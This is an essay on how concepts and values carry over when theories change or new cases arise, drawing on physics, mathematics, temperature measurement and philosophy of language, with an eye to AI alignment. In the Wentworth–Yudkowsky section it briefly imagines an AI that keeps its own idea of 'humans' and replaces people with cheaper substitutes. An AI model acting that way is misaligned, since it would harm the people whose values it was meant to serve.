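These arguments show that rest mass is the more useful concept today. They are weaker evidence about what Newton meant by "mass", because physicists settled on rest mass long after he died. In the 1960s Max Born, a leading physicist, still wrote that a body's mass grows with its speed. Armstrong's worry about contraception applies here too, since people who have kept one of two candidates tend to say that it was what everyone meant. Rest mass may also be replaced. Duerr and Pitts (2026), in *From Mass to Energy-Momentum*, argue that mass is no longer a fundamental notion in relativistic field theory, which describes matter as quantities spread through space and time. They see rest energy as its successor, filling some of mass's old roles but not all.

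Most scientific words have survived changes of theory more easily. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, starts from the idea that such a word means roughly "whatever plays this role in the theory". Nobody can say exactly which of the theory's claims belong to the definition, but usually this doesn't matter. For example, atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, there is a different kind for each element, and they combine in simple whole-number ratios. As long as the same things meet all three conditions, it makes no difference which conditions define "atom". When the imprecision does leave open what a word refers to, Papineau recommends tightening the definition. If Field is right, "mass" is such a word, because different quantities took over different parts of its role.

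### Who exists now?

The same thing can happen to a value. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) imagines an AI whose programmer thinks in Newtonian terms and wants it to care only about people who exist now. The programmer dies, and the AI adopts relativity, in which observers who move differently disagree about what is happening "now" in distant places.

Observers in relative motion disagree about what time it is now in a distant place, and the size of the disagreement is their relative speed times the distance, divided by *c*². If one copy of the AI is moving toward a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away at 30 kilometres per second relative to another copy, they differ by 250 years about the present moment there. They could agree on every physical fact and still disagree about whether a generation of settlers matters. As the Earth turns, a settler could even start to matter, stop mattering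 and start again.

The post lists several repairs. The AI could choose a standard observer, as people chose a standard time zone. It could count only people born early enough for light from their birth to have reached it, or everyone whose birth it can no longer influence. It could also drop the rule and guess what the programmer would have wanted. The post describes all of these as somewhat counterintuitive and doesn't identify a correct one. But between opposite sides of the Earth, the same two copies would disagree by only about four millionths of a second, so a rule about people who exist now works well for anyone who only has to deal with this planet.

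### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that when X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X, rather than give up the old value. Its example is an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some of its members might despair because the universe contains no heat at the basic level. Arbital recommends that they go on valuing warmth and learn to see it in the moving particles.

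This claim is about what people should do, so it doesn't conflict with Dai's description of what they actually do. The argument for it begins by separating two statements that are easy to confuse. "Heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe" is a discovery in physics. "So nothing is really warm, and warmth is not worth caring about" adds a judgment about value that physics has not established. A person who despairs on learning that love depends on chemistry has added the same kind of judgment.

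Arbital accepts that the rescue isn't logically required. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth and one that cares about moving particles are both consistent, and neither has any reason to become the other. The argument is meant for people who are still confused, and it relies on their finding it more sensible to care about moving particles. Dai had raised the harder possibility that everyday concepts, a jumble that evolution put together, have no principled translation. Many people dislike arbitrary choices in morality, so a translation that looked arbitrary might not satisfy them.

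The default works best when X corresponds to a single Y, as heat does to the motion of particles. Arbital admits that "warmth" would be harder to rescue if people had always used the word for both fireplaces and chili peppers. They might then keep valuing both, or decide that one had never been worth valuing. "Mass" and "people who exist now" also have two candidate meanings, and the advice to keep what one valued doesn't help someone choose between them.

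The Arbital article also argues against rescuing everything. Suppose the species had believed that heat was an invisible fluid called caloric, and had come to value the fluid. When the theory fails, it would be silly to look for the most similar fluid and value that. It makes more sense to go back to the original feeling about warmth and start again from there. The article suggests the same approach for someone who believed that goodness is whatever God commands and then stopped believing in God. It leaves open how far back people should go. Many of the moral ideas they now value most, such as equal rights, may owe something to factual beliefs they have since given up.

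### Why new theories leave old cases alone

People can still use concepts like "chair" and "sunrise" after a change of theory because scientists accept a new theory only if it reproduces what people have already observed. This has little to do with the concepts themselves. Relativity, for example, had to agree with Newton's laws at low speeds, where they had worked for two centuries, so all the candidates for "mass" also agree at those speeds. A new theory therefore tends to keep a concept's usual features together in the cases where people have always found them together. People can go on using the concept in those cases with almost no effort, as Dai thinks they do.

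Human concepts have survived changes of theory almost entirely in familiar cases, and "mass" and "now" became unclear when people followed the new theory well beyond those cases. We also remember the concepts that survived, such as those of chairs and heat, and forget those that didn't, such as caloric and phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things. Papineau thinks "phlogiston" refers to nothing, and anyone who had valued phlogiston would have had nothing to rescue.

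These successes still count despite the sceptic's objection. A mind can fail at a theory shift even in familiar cases, as when the change-collecting robot fails with ordinary coins in an ordinary house, or AIXI-atomic loses track of ordinary diamonds. People generally avoid such failures, which is evidence that a mind can carry its goals over to the clear cases. That was the first of the two parts of the formal solution sought on Arbital.

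This is less reassuring when the agent is powerful, because new theories also bring new abilities. Someone who understands nuclei well enough can make a diamond out of carbon-14, and must then decide whether that is what she wanted.

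## Can analogy with known cases decide new ones?

Someone who has just made a diamond out of carbon-14 can ask what she wanted diamonds for. It will do for cutting glass, because its atoms are bonded in the same way as an ordinary diamond's and it is just as hard, but it may not do for a ring, because carbon-14 is radioactive.

Analogy may offer a reply to the objection that people's concepts work only in familiar cases. A concept may include relations between things, and purposes, as well as the things people have applied it to. People could then use the same relations and purposes to judge a new case. Their verdict would be neither arbitrary nor mere habit, and anyone with the same relations and purposes in mind should reach the same one. But everything resembles everything else in some respect, so the reply needs a way to tell good analogies from bad ones.

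### What a good analogy keeps

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a theory of analogy called structure-mapping. One of her examples was the old comparison between the solar system and the atom. People pair each object in the familiar case with one in the new case, such as the Sun with the nucleus and a planet with an electron. They ignore what each object is like on its own, such as the Sun's yellow colour, and keep the relations between objects. The Sun attracts the planet and is much more massive than it, and the planet goes round the Sun. They then infer that the electron goes round the nucleus.

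Gentner also explained why people find some analogies better than others. People prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system, especially a causal one. The Sun attracts the planet and is more massive, and together these facts make the planet go round the Sun, so people carry all three relations over to the atom. They leave out that the Sun is hotter than the planet, because this has nothing to do with the orbit.

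The theory describes how people draw analogies, but an analogy that is good by its standard can still be wrong. For example, electrons don't travel round the nucleus as planets travel round the Sun. People also follow analogies selectively. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly, but few say that submarines swim, though the comparison with fish looks as good as the one with birds.

The convincing robot dog raises a further difficulty, because a real dog belongs to two connected systems of relations. In one, it has parents, eats, falls ill and may have puppies. In the other, it greets its owner, guards the house and keeps her company. The robot fits only the second. The preference for connected systems that Gentner describes explains why the colour of the robot's fur matters little, but it doesn't determine which system to use when judging whether the robot is a dog.

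### Powers of two

Mathematics has cleaner examples. Children learn that 2³ means 2 × 2 × 2, so the exponent counts how many twos to multiply. This gives no clear meaning to 2⁻¹, since nobody can write down minus one twos. But powers also obey a rule: to multiply two powers of the same number, add the exponents. For example, 2² × 2³ = 2⁵, or 4 × 8 = 32. Suppose we give up the counting and keep the rule:

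- 2⁰ × 2³ = 2³, so 2⁰ × 8 = 8, and 2⁰ must be 1.
- 2⁻¹ × 2¹ = 2⁰, so 2⁻¹ × 2 = 1, and 2⁻¹ must be the reciprocal of 2, which is ½.
- 2^½ × 2^½ = 2¹, so 2^½ must be a square root of 2.

Someone could take these steps in a different order, starting with 2⁻¹ × 2² = 2¹, which makes 2⁻¹ equal to ½, and then working out that 2⁰ = 2⁻¹ × 2¹ = 1. People who work independently and start in different places will get the same answers if they keep the same rule, as they should if the reply is right.

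The rule alone doesn't determine every value. Both √2 and −√2 give 2 when squared, so mathematicians also require powers of a positive number to be positive. To determine 2^√2, they must also require that the value change without sudden jumps as the exponent increases. These requirements don't conflict, and they continue patterns that people already knew.

At 0⁰, two patterns do conflict. Any other number to the power 0 is 1, which suggests that 0⁰ is 1. Zero to any positive power is 0, which suggests that 0⁰ is 0. The rule about adding exponents doesn't decide between them, because it requires that 0⁰ × 0⁰ = 0⁰, and both 0 and 1 satisfy this. Mathematicians settle the matter according to their purposes, which differ between parts of mathematics. Those who work with polynomials usually set 0⁰ equal to 1, because this saves them from writing exceptions into standard formulas. Those who work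 in calculus often leave it undefined, because when a base and an exponent both approach zero, the power can approach different values.

### When old principles conflict

*Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories* (Shapiro, 2025) describes a similar conflict in the idea of "same size". One principle, which goes back to Euclid, is that a part is smaller than the whole. Another is that two collections are the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. The principles never conflict for finite collections. But the even numbers are part of the whole numbers, and we can pair each whole number with its double, 1 with 2, 2 with 4 and so on. By the first principle there are fewer even numbers than whole numbers, and by the second there are equally many.

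Galileo and Leibniz concluded that we can't compare infinite collections by size. Modern mathematicians follow Georg Cantor, who kept the pairing principle and gave up Euclid's. In 2009 the philosopher Paolo Mancosu showed that a consistent theory can instead keep Euclid's principle and give up pairing, though it is less elegant than Cantor's and needs some rather arbitrary settings. Cantor's theory therefore doesn't establish that "same size" had meant pairing all along, or that Euclid's principle was a mistake by people who had considered too few cases. Shapiro concludes that mathematicians resolve such conflicts by choosing which principle to keep, and that afterwards there may be no fact about whether they have changed the word's meaning.

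Shapiro finds the same thing in the history of the word "polyhedron", which covers solids with flat faces, such as cubes. The mathematician Leonhard Euler noticed that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, always seems to be 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But for a picture frame made of four bars with mitred corners, 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Some mathematicians said the frame wasn't a real polyhedron, and others said Euler was wrong. Shapiro thinks the old concept didn't settle which group was right, and that both responses taught people a lot about geometry.

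Cantor's theory is simpler, which gives mathematicians a good reason to prefer it. But a good reason to extend a concept in one way is not evidence that the concept already required that extension. An artificial agent might extend its designers' concept in the most elegant way and still end up with something they didn't want.

### Temperature beyond the thermometer

Scientists can test an extension of a concept against the world as well as against other rules. NYU's course slides on *Inventing Temperature*, a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, give an example. In the eighteenth century, the standard thermometer was a glass tube of mercury. Mercury freezes in a Siberian winter and boils well below the temperature of a pottery kiln, so people needed another way to measure temperature in both places.

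People using mercury thermometers didn't immediately notice that they had reached the instrument's limit. In Siberia between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin recorded −120°F and trusted his thermometer, but the mercury in it had frozen. Thomas Hutchins later measured the freezing point at Fort Albany, in what is now Canada, by putting a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury. The mercury outside froze first, so he could take a reading while the mercury in the thermometer was still liquid. He got −40°F, which is also −40°C. But this assumed that mercury contracts steadily all the way down to its freezing point, which can't be checked with a mercury thermometer alone.

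In 1837 Claude Pouillet compared three methods of measuring temperature that depend on different physical processes: the expansion of air, the expansion of alcohol, and the electric current from a heated junction of two metals. All three seemed to change in proportion to one another between the freezing point of water and the temperature of a very cold paste. The electrical method put mercury's freezing point at −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that.

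Extending the scale upward was harder. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured kiln temperatures by how much clay shrank when fired (Royal Society, *Degrees Wedgwood*, 2023). He moulded pieces of clay to fit the widest part of a tapering brass gauge, which marked zero. The more a piece shrank, the further along the gauge it fitted. To convert his degrees to Fahrenheit, he measured the expansion of a piece of silver, which he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. He concluded that his zero was about 1,077°F and that each of his degrees equalled 130 Fahrenheit degrees. Copper melted at 27 on his scale, so he put its melting point at 1,077 + 27 × 130 = 4,587°F.

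This was more than twice the true figure. Other investigators timed how long hot objects took to cool, weighed the ice they melted, or measured the expansion of air or platinum. Here are some of the results:

| Melting point | Wedgwood's conversion | Methods without clay | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 4,717°F | 1,000–2,233°F | 1,763°F |
| Copper | 4,587°F | 1,450–2,548°F | 1,984°F |
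| Gold | 5,237°F | 1,301–2,590°F | 1,948°F |
| Cast iron | 17,977°F | 1,601–3,479°F | 2,100–2,190°F |

Each rival method also relied on an unproven assumption. For example, weighing melted ice gives the right temperature only if a hot object releases the same amount of heat for every degree it cools. Chang argues that each rival was as poorly founded as Wedgwood's clay method, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another. In the table, they agree only roughly, but they all put these melting points far below where Wedgwood did.

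Wedgwood's conversion to Fahrenheit failed because the clay didn't shrink steadily as it got hotter, so no fixed rate could have worked. By modern values, each Wedgwood degree covers about 35 Fahrenheit degrees between his zero and the melting point of copper, but only 1 or 2 between the melting points of copper and cast iron.

Chang gives two conditions for extending a measurement to a new range. The old and new methods must give consistent results where both work, and the new method must fit whatever the concept already means in the new range. Potters had no thermometer for a kiln, but they knew that a fire that melts iron is hotter than one that only makes it glow, and any new scale had to preserve that order.

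In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations people use to measure it, so a new operation brings a new concept and strictly needs a new name. He considered the distance to a star and the distance to a goalpost different kinds of thing, because nobody can lay a ruler between here and the star. He would therefore have said that Wedgwood invented a new concept rather than extending temperature.

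Chang replies that Wedgwood would then have had no reason to look for a conversion. Wedgwood and his readers already believed that the same property existed in the kiln, though nobody could yet measure it there reliably. That belief explains what they were trying to do, but it isn't evidence that they were right. The better evidence is that methods based on air, platinum and melting ice gave broadly similar results, which would be a strange coincidence if they measured unrelated things.

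Bridgman's caution was still sensible, because physicists couldn't know in advance that the methods would agree. Different ways of measuring mass had agreed for two centuries before relativity showed that they could give different results.

A person's body, memories and personality are rather like thermometers with overlapping ranges. In everyday life they agree, so any one of them is enough to tell a friend from a stranger. The concept of temperature could be extended beyond its old range because different ways of measuring it still roughly agreed there. But if an accident in hyperspace sent someone's memories one way and her personality another, the measures of identity would disagree, and we would have no other measure to check them against.

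### The islanders and the aeroplane

The order of the steps didn't affect the powers of two, but it does matter for the imaginary islanders that the philosopher Mark Wilson described in 1982. Jackman's *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (1999) develops the story. The islanders have a word, "ave", for the birds on their island, which are the only flying things they have ever seen. They believe all aves are alive and only aves can fly.

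An islander called Edwin sees an aeroplane in the sky and calls it an ave without hesitation. When it lands, he finds that it isn't alive, and decides that he was wrong to think all aves were living things. If he had first seen the aeroplane parked on the ground, he would have said just as confidently that it wasn't an ave. On seeing it take off, he would have concluded that things other than aves can fly. Either way, he would feel that he was using the word as he always had.

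In a version of the story in *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?*, Edwin finds the aeroplane after it has crashed and takes it for a house, because it has a hard shell and room for people. Since it isn't made of wood, he gives up his belief that all houses are wooden, and feels that "house" had always covered such things. Whether he calls the machine a bird or a house depends on where he first saw it.

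This is a serious problem for the reply from analogy. By the end, Edwin knows that the aeroplane flies and isn't alive, whichever he learned first, and at each step he follows a good analogy with what he already knows. He feels that he has always meant the same thing, but this is no evidence for his verdict, because he would have felt the same about the opposite one. Armstrong suspected something similar about the values people kept after contraception arrived.

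Jackman also retells a real case from Wilson. Around 1820, naturalists gave the name "Grant's zebra" to a zebra from Kenya. A few years later they named a different-looking one, from what is now Zimbabwe, "Chapman's zebra". They discovered only afterward that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and shade into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have said that Grant's zebra lives across most of East Africa and changes gradually toward the south. "Grant's zebra has striped feet" would then have been false, because the zebras in Zimbabwe don't have striped feet.

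Jackman thinks later use helps determine what a word meant all along. Whether a battle was "the final battle" depends on what happens after it, and he thinks the meaning of "ave" can depend on later events too. But a new use must preserve enough of the speakers' firmly held beliefs, and no rival use may preserve significantly more. "Bird" and "flying thing" both meet these conditions as meanings of "ave".

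Many philosophers find this hard to believe. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* argues that if Edwin's understanding stays the same, he must already have some unconscious belief that allows for whatever he will encounter, and that nobody can explain how a belief could allow for events that haven't happened yet. Jackman (2005) later defends the view in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, accusing such critics of confusing people's general beliefs about meaning with how they actually report what others said and thought.

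Even if Jackman is right, his view gives designers little help. It implies that Edwin is not wrong whether he first sees the aeroplane flying or parked, but if the future is open, nothing settled what "ave" meant the day before the aeroplane arrived. Someone who could choose how Edwin first saw it could also choose what he would later say he had always meant. An artificial agent that consults people about strange cases might have this power, because it could decide which cases to show them first.

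Nobody has tried the experiment with aeroplanes, but judgments about people show a hint of the same effect. When De Freitas and Rips told readers that the dead original had been revived, some who had already chosen the copy stayed with it. Yet nobody chose the copy in the simplest story, where the original never died. The stories differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence. A better test would give different groups the same facts in different orders and compare their final answers.

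### How common are such paths?

Wilson then looked for real examples in physics and engineering. Brandom (2007), in *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages*, describes several of them, including hardness. Engineers measure hardness by pressing, scratching or striking a material. Compression works well for rubber, and scratching works well for ceramics. For a material in between, the result can depend on whether they extend the tests for soft materials or the tests for brittle ones, so there may be no simple fact about which of two samples is harder.

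Square roots behave like this too. Complex numbers lie on a plane, with 1 to the right of zero, −1 to the left, and *i* and −*i* above and below. Start at 1, whose square root we take to be 1, and walk halfway round the circle centred on zero to −1. The square root turns through half the angle that we do, so it makes a quarter turn. It ends at *i* if we walk anticlockwise and at −*i* if we walk clockwise. The root changes smoothly at every step of both walks, yet they give different square roots of −1.

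Wilson compares such a concept to an atlas, as De Benedetto explains in *Taming conceptual wanderings* (2021). Each map works well for its own region, the maps join only loosely, and none of them is the master copy. Brandom asks how far this applies outside physics and engineering. It may be peculiar to technical concepts, or we may have noticed it there only because engineers have studied them so closely. It may also be that any concept will behave like this if people push it hard enough. That would be the most worrying possibility for alignment, because a powerful agent is likely to push concepts very hard.

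### Does the world settle the matter?

Perhaps Edwin has less freedom than he seems to. In the 1980s the philosopher David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others. Things that share a natural property really resemble one another, as two electrons with the same charge do, while grue things may have little in common. In Lewis's view, a word like "green" refers to the property that best combines being natural with fitting how people use the word. "Green" therefore means green rather than grue, although both properties fit everything people have said.

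If birds form a more natural group than flying things, then "ave" always meant bird, and Edwin is wrong to call the aeroplane an ave, even if it feels right. This answer works well when one candidate meaning is clearly more natural, but it helps less when three women might each count as a child's mother. People also don't always care about the most natural candidate. For example, an islander who watches the sky for things that might fall on him has good reason to count aeroplanes as aves.

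Lewis's claim is about what words refer to. A designer also needs to know whether an artificial mind would form the same concepts as people. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a wide variety of minds would, because the world makes some ways of summarising it much more useful than others. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must have narrowed down the possible meanings a great deal before hearing the word.

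Wentworth thinks much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI is about whether this hypothesis is true. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he writes that if the hypothesis fails badly, a 99% chance of catastrophe seems reasonable to him. In that case, an AI that wanted to keep "humans" around would have its own idea of what a human was, and might replace us with something that fit that idea but took fewer resources. He gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of perhaps 10 to 20%.

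In a reply that appears to be his, Yudkowsky writes that he would not be surprised to find the concept of an electron in an AI, because electrons are part of the environment. He expects much larger differences in concepts that depend on the mind that uses them, such as "easy to understand", since what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it. He puts human values in this group, but not "apple", "gluon" or "marriage". Another reader questioned "marriage", because after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say that a couple had never been married, while others would say that they had.

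Another commenter thought that an AI would need a concept of human values just to predict what people do. That seems plausible, but as the commenter noted, needing the concept wouldn't give the AI a reason to share those values.

### When a concept is sure to translate

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem gives exact conditions for part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains what they see by a latent variable, which is something they don't observe directly. Call Alice's variable A and Bob's B. The theorem assumes two things:

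- **Agreement:** Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** each latent variable explains the whole connection between the two parts. Once Alice knows A, learning about X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A), and the same holds for B.

Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows the value of B can work out the value of A, whatever variable Bob happens to use. She has this guarantee if and only if A also meets a third condition:

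- **Redundancy:** either part of the world is enough by itself to determine A. That is, A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable that meets both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can find the temperature by measuring either of two small regions some distance apart, so it meets redundancy. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the movements of molecules in one region from those in the other, so it also meets mediation.

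If X₁ and X₂ each determine A, then A is information they share. B explains their whole connection, so it contains all the information they share and therefore determines A as well. Redundancy is also necessary. The assumptions allow Bob to use X₁ itself as his latent variable, in which case Alice's guarantee requires X₁ to determine A. He could equally have used X₂, so X₂ must determine A too.

The conditions only need to hold approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The more common side is nearly always the same in both batches. Someone who knows the results of one batch has, on average, about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the more common side in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common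 side.

But natural latents don't always exist. Suppose two coins agree three times out of four. Looking at one coin doesn't tell you for certain how the other landed, so no informative variable meets the redundancy condition exactly. The coins are still correlated, and something has to explain the correlation.

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss persons, but we can try their conditions on one. Let X₁ and X₂ be two meetings with your sister, and let the latent variable be who she is. Either meeting is enough to recognise her, so redundancy roughly holds. Mediation fails if the meetings are a day apart, because she may have the same cold at both, and knowing who she is doesn't explain that. Adding her cold and current worries to the variable would improve mediation but weaken redundancy, because a short meeting might not reveal them all. Both conditions hold better if the meetings are ten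 years apart, since colds pass and her lasting traits remain. A person may therefore be an approximate natural latent over long periods.

Agreement between observers is a problem when one of them is a powerful AI. The AI might notice signs of illness in a woman's walk that her family can't see, and so make different predictions about their next meeting with her. Designers would have to choose observations coarse enough for people and the AI to agree about them.

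Suppose all the theorem's conditions hold. In ordinary life, "whoever has her body" and "whoever has her memories" always pick out the same woman, so each variable determines the other. If one is a natural latent, so is the other, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. The same is true of the 64 rules for "dog", which all give the same answer for every animal anyone has seen. If a machine later moves memories between bodies, the two variables will have different values, and the probabilities Alice and Bob agreed on will no longer describe the world.

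The theorem is therefore much more useful for a theory shift than for a case shift. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory explains the connection between them in its own terms, then a natural latent in the old theory is guaranteed to have a translation in the new one. But in a case shift, such as when your sister's body and memories are separated, Alice and Bob could translate both variables perfectly and still not know whether the body or the memories are your sister.

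## Can ordinary speakers rely on experts to decide?

Most people couldn't say whether a stone made of carbon-14 is a diamond, but they could ask a chemist. This suggests a second reply to the sceptic. One person's concepts may be grounded only in cases familiar to her, but she can practise deference, which means using a word with the intention that people who know more settle what it applies to. Her word could then apply correctly to things she can't sort herself, as long as someone in her community can.

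### Elms and gold rings

Putnam's 1975 essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"* explains how ordinary speakers can rely on experts. He said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and his idea of each was just of a common tree that loses its leaves. But when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. His own idea of an elm can't explain this, because his idea of a beech was exactly the same. His word "elm" meant elms because he had borrowed it from people who could tell the trees apart.

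Putnam called this reliance on experts the division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is really gold. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word, but only the people who test it need to know how. Putnam compared many words to steamships, which need a crew, and thought philosophers had treated words too much like hammers, which one person can use. He didn't think every word depends on experts, and "chair" is one that doesn't.

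His most famous example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants call it "water". Putnam held that our word doesn't apply to XYZ, nor theirs to H₂O, and that this was already true in 1750, before either planet had developed chemistry. So a man on Earth in 1750 and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings about "water" while talking about different liquids.

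Experts couldn't have helped these two men, because nobody in 1750 could tell the liquids apart. Their words differ because the liquids around them have different hidden natures. Putnam remarked that we could also see this as a division of labour across time, with speakers in 1750 relying on chemists who hadn't been born. In another version, Twin Earth's pots are molybdenum instead of aluminium, and its people have swapped the two names. Ordinary speakers can't tell the metals apart, but metallurgists on either planet easily can.

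Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, applied a similar idea to beliefs. His argument has three steps:

1. A man has had arthritis in his wrists and ankles for years. He tells his doctor he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it there. The man is surprised, but he accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
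2. Now imagine the same man, with the same body, pains and history, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for some ailments outside the joints. He says the same words to his doctor.
3. In this second community, he doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He has never learned a word that means arthritis, and his sentence, which was false in the first community, could now be true.

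Nothing inside the man has changed, so Burge concludes that what he believes depends partly on how people around him use the word. In the first community his concept excludes thighs, although he would have included them if nobody had corrected him.

The man withdraws his claim instead of complaining that the doctor has misunderstood him. This counts against the idea that he had a private notion that did include thighs, and only learned from the doctor how other people talk. He now calls the pain something else, but he still worries about his thigh and wants it treated. So a person can let experts decide what a word applies to without letting them decide what she cares about.

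There is also an older doubt about whether a person can think about a thing just by using a word whose meaning she leaves to experts. According to *The Significance of the Division of Linguistic Labor*, the philosopher Gareth Evans accepted, and Putnam rejected, the principle that a person can think about a thing only if she can distinguish it from others. If Evans was right, it is unclear whether someone who confuses elms with beeches has any thoughts about elms in particular. Perhaps she can distinguish elms as the trees that foresters call elms, but then she has to know who the foresters are.

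### Do people really defer?

Putnam and Burge relied on what seemed natural to say about their examples. Psychologists have tested whether people actually defer to experts. In one experiment, people chose how to settle which of two categories a hard-to-place object belonged to. For natural kinds, such as plants and animals, 75% would ask an expert, while for artificial objects, such as something between a boat and a ship, 63% said you could call it whichever you want.

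People may ignore an expert's answer even after asking for it. When experimenters told people how experts had classified borderline plants and animals, about half changed their answers to agree. But about a quarter changed their answers to agree with non-experts, so respect for expertise may explain only about half of the switching. Experiments with chemical substances also found limited deference to experts and some deference to non-experts.

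The word "water" has had the most attention. In *Water Is Not H2O*, Malt (1994) asked people how much H₂O various liquids contain, including some we don't call "water". The four experiments involved 159 undergraduates. On average, they thought that tea was 91% H₂O and salt water 83%. If people called a liquid "water" whenever it contained enough H₂O, any minimum low enough to include salt water would also include tea. Malt found that beliefs about H₂O didn't account well for which liquids people call water.

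This is weak evidence against deference, because tea and salt water are mixtures. We seem to name mixtures partly by where they come from and what they are for. A student could let chemists decide what water is, agree that a cup of tea is mostly water, and still be annoyed if she ordered water and got tea.

Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, avoided this difficulty by using stories like Putnam's. They recruited 600 people online. Each read about a metal, an animal or a liquid that lacked the hidden nature of gold, tigers or water. In half of the stories it was a perfect lookalike, and in the other half it looked different too. People then chose one of three statements. For water, these were that the liquid is water, that it is not water, or that there is a sense in which it is water but ultimately, if you think about what it really means to be water, a sense in which it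 isn't. Here are the answers of the 391 people who passed two checks of their understanding:

| Story | Both, in different senses | It is | It is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike of gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Lookalike of tigers | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Lookalike of water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Unlike gold in every way | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Unlike tigers in every way | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Unlike water in every way | 15% | 4% | 81% |

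Only a quarter of these readers gave Putnam's answer to Twin Earth, a plain "it is not". In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed answer separately, on a scale from 1 to 7. For lookalikes, the claim that the thing in a sense belongs to the kind averaged 4.7, and the claim that in a sense it doesn't averaged 4.4, both slightly above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people have two separate criteria for belonging to a natural kind, one based on superficial features and one on deeper causes.

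They also expected people to choose between the criteria according to the situation. In a third experiment, 456 people judged the lookalikes in different settings. In one, a town bans home-made pools of water without approval, and an astronaut fills his pool with the liquid from Twin Earth. In another, a university tells its chemistry instructors to give students a sample of water, and the astronaut hands out the same liquid. People were more willing to count the lookalikes as the real thing in the town's cases than in the university's. The experimenters found the same pattern with genetically modified salmon, which a town might tax and a laboratory might study. They tested this with 150 people online and 193 graduate students, most of whom were at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford or Yale. The effect was small, with the setting accounting for between 4% and 7% of the variation in people's ratings.

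Jussi Haukioja, a philosopher who commented on the experiments, pointed out that the mixed answer ties hidden nature to the words "ultimately" and "really". People who chose it may have meant that hidden nature decides what the liquid is, as Putnam would say. Haukioja suggested also offering the reverse answer, that the liquid is in a sense not water but ultimately is. He also thought that people might count the astronaut's pool as water for legal purposes because the astronaut had broken the spirit of the rule. Another commentator, Daniel Weiskopf, objected to the label "superficial" because the lookalike of gold also has gold's weight, conductivity and melting point, so people may have been classifying it by what they could do with it.

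Another problem with using the stories to test deference is that they already include an expert verdict. Scientists report that the lookalike belongs to a different scientific category, but that this matters only for scientific classification. A reader who deferred to them completely might well choose the mixed answer, since the scientists had more or less given it. A better test would leave out the second part of their report to see whether people still said "both".

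Two other experiments with similar stories supported the view that hidden nature alone decides, but three found that people also use appearance, and that their answers change gradually as the new sample becomes less like familiar ones. It seems safe to conclude that people defer to experts on some questions and for some purposes. This helps with the gold ring, but an expert may be answering a different question from the one an ordinary speaker was asking.

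### Did anyone discover that whales aren't fish?

Experts can extend a community's concepts to new cases only if they have some basis for doing so. On the usual account, they discover what a word has applied to all along, as when biologists found that people had been wrong to call whales fish.

LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, rejects this story. He accepts that biologists discovered many facts about whales and their ancestry, but thinks they chose to use "fish" in a way that leaves whales out. Earlier speakers used the word differently, and their use didn't settle whether "whales are fish" was true. Biologists could have gone on calling whales fish, or could have decided that "fish" doesn't name a natural kind at all. But they could not rightly have decided that whales were rodents.

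The history of the word "fish" supports him. Biologists could not have found a natural group that people had meant by the word all along, because a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon. A group based on ancestry that included both lungfish and salmon would also include cows, whales and people. We still call the lungfish a fish and the whale a mammal, which is sensible, but the evidence about ancestry didn't require it.

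Jade is a real case that closely resembles Twin Earth. According to Levy's 2004 review of LaPorte's book, Chinese craftsmen worked for thousands of years with one kind of jade, the mineral now called nephrite. Then they came across jadeite, which has very similar properties but a different composition. They knew nephrite so well that they immediately recognized the new stone as a different mineral. If Putnam's answer to Twin Earth were the only correct one, they should have refused to call it jade. But after a period of debate, they used the word for both.

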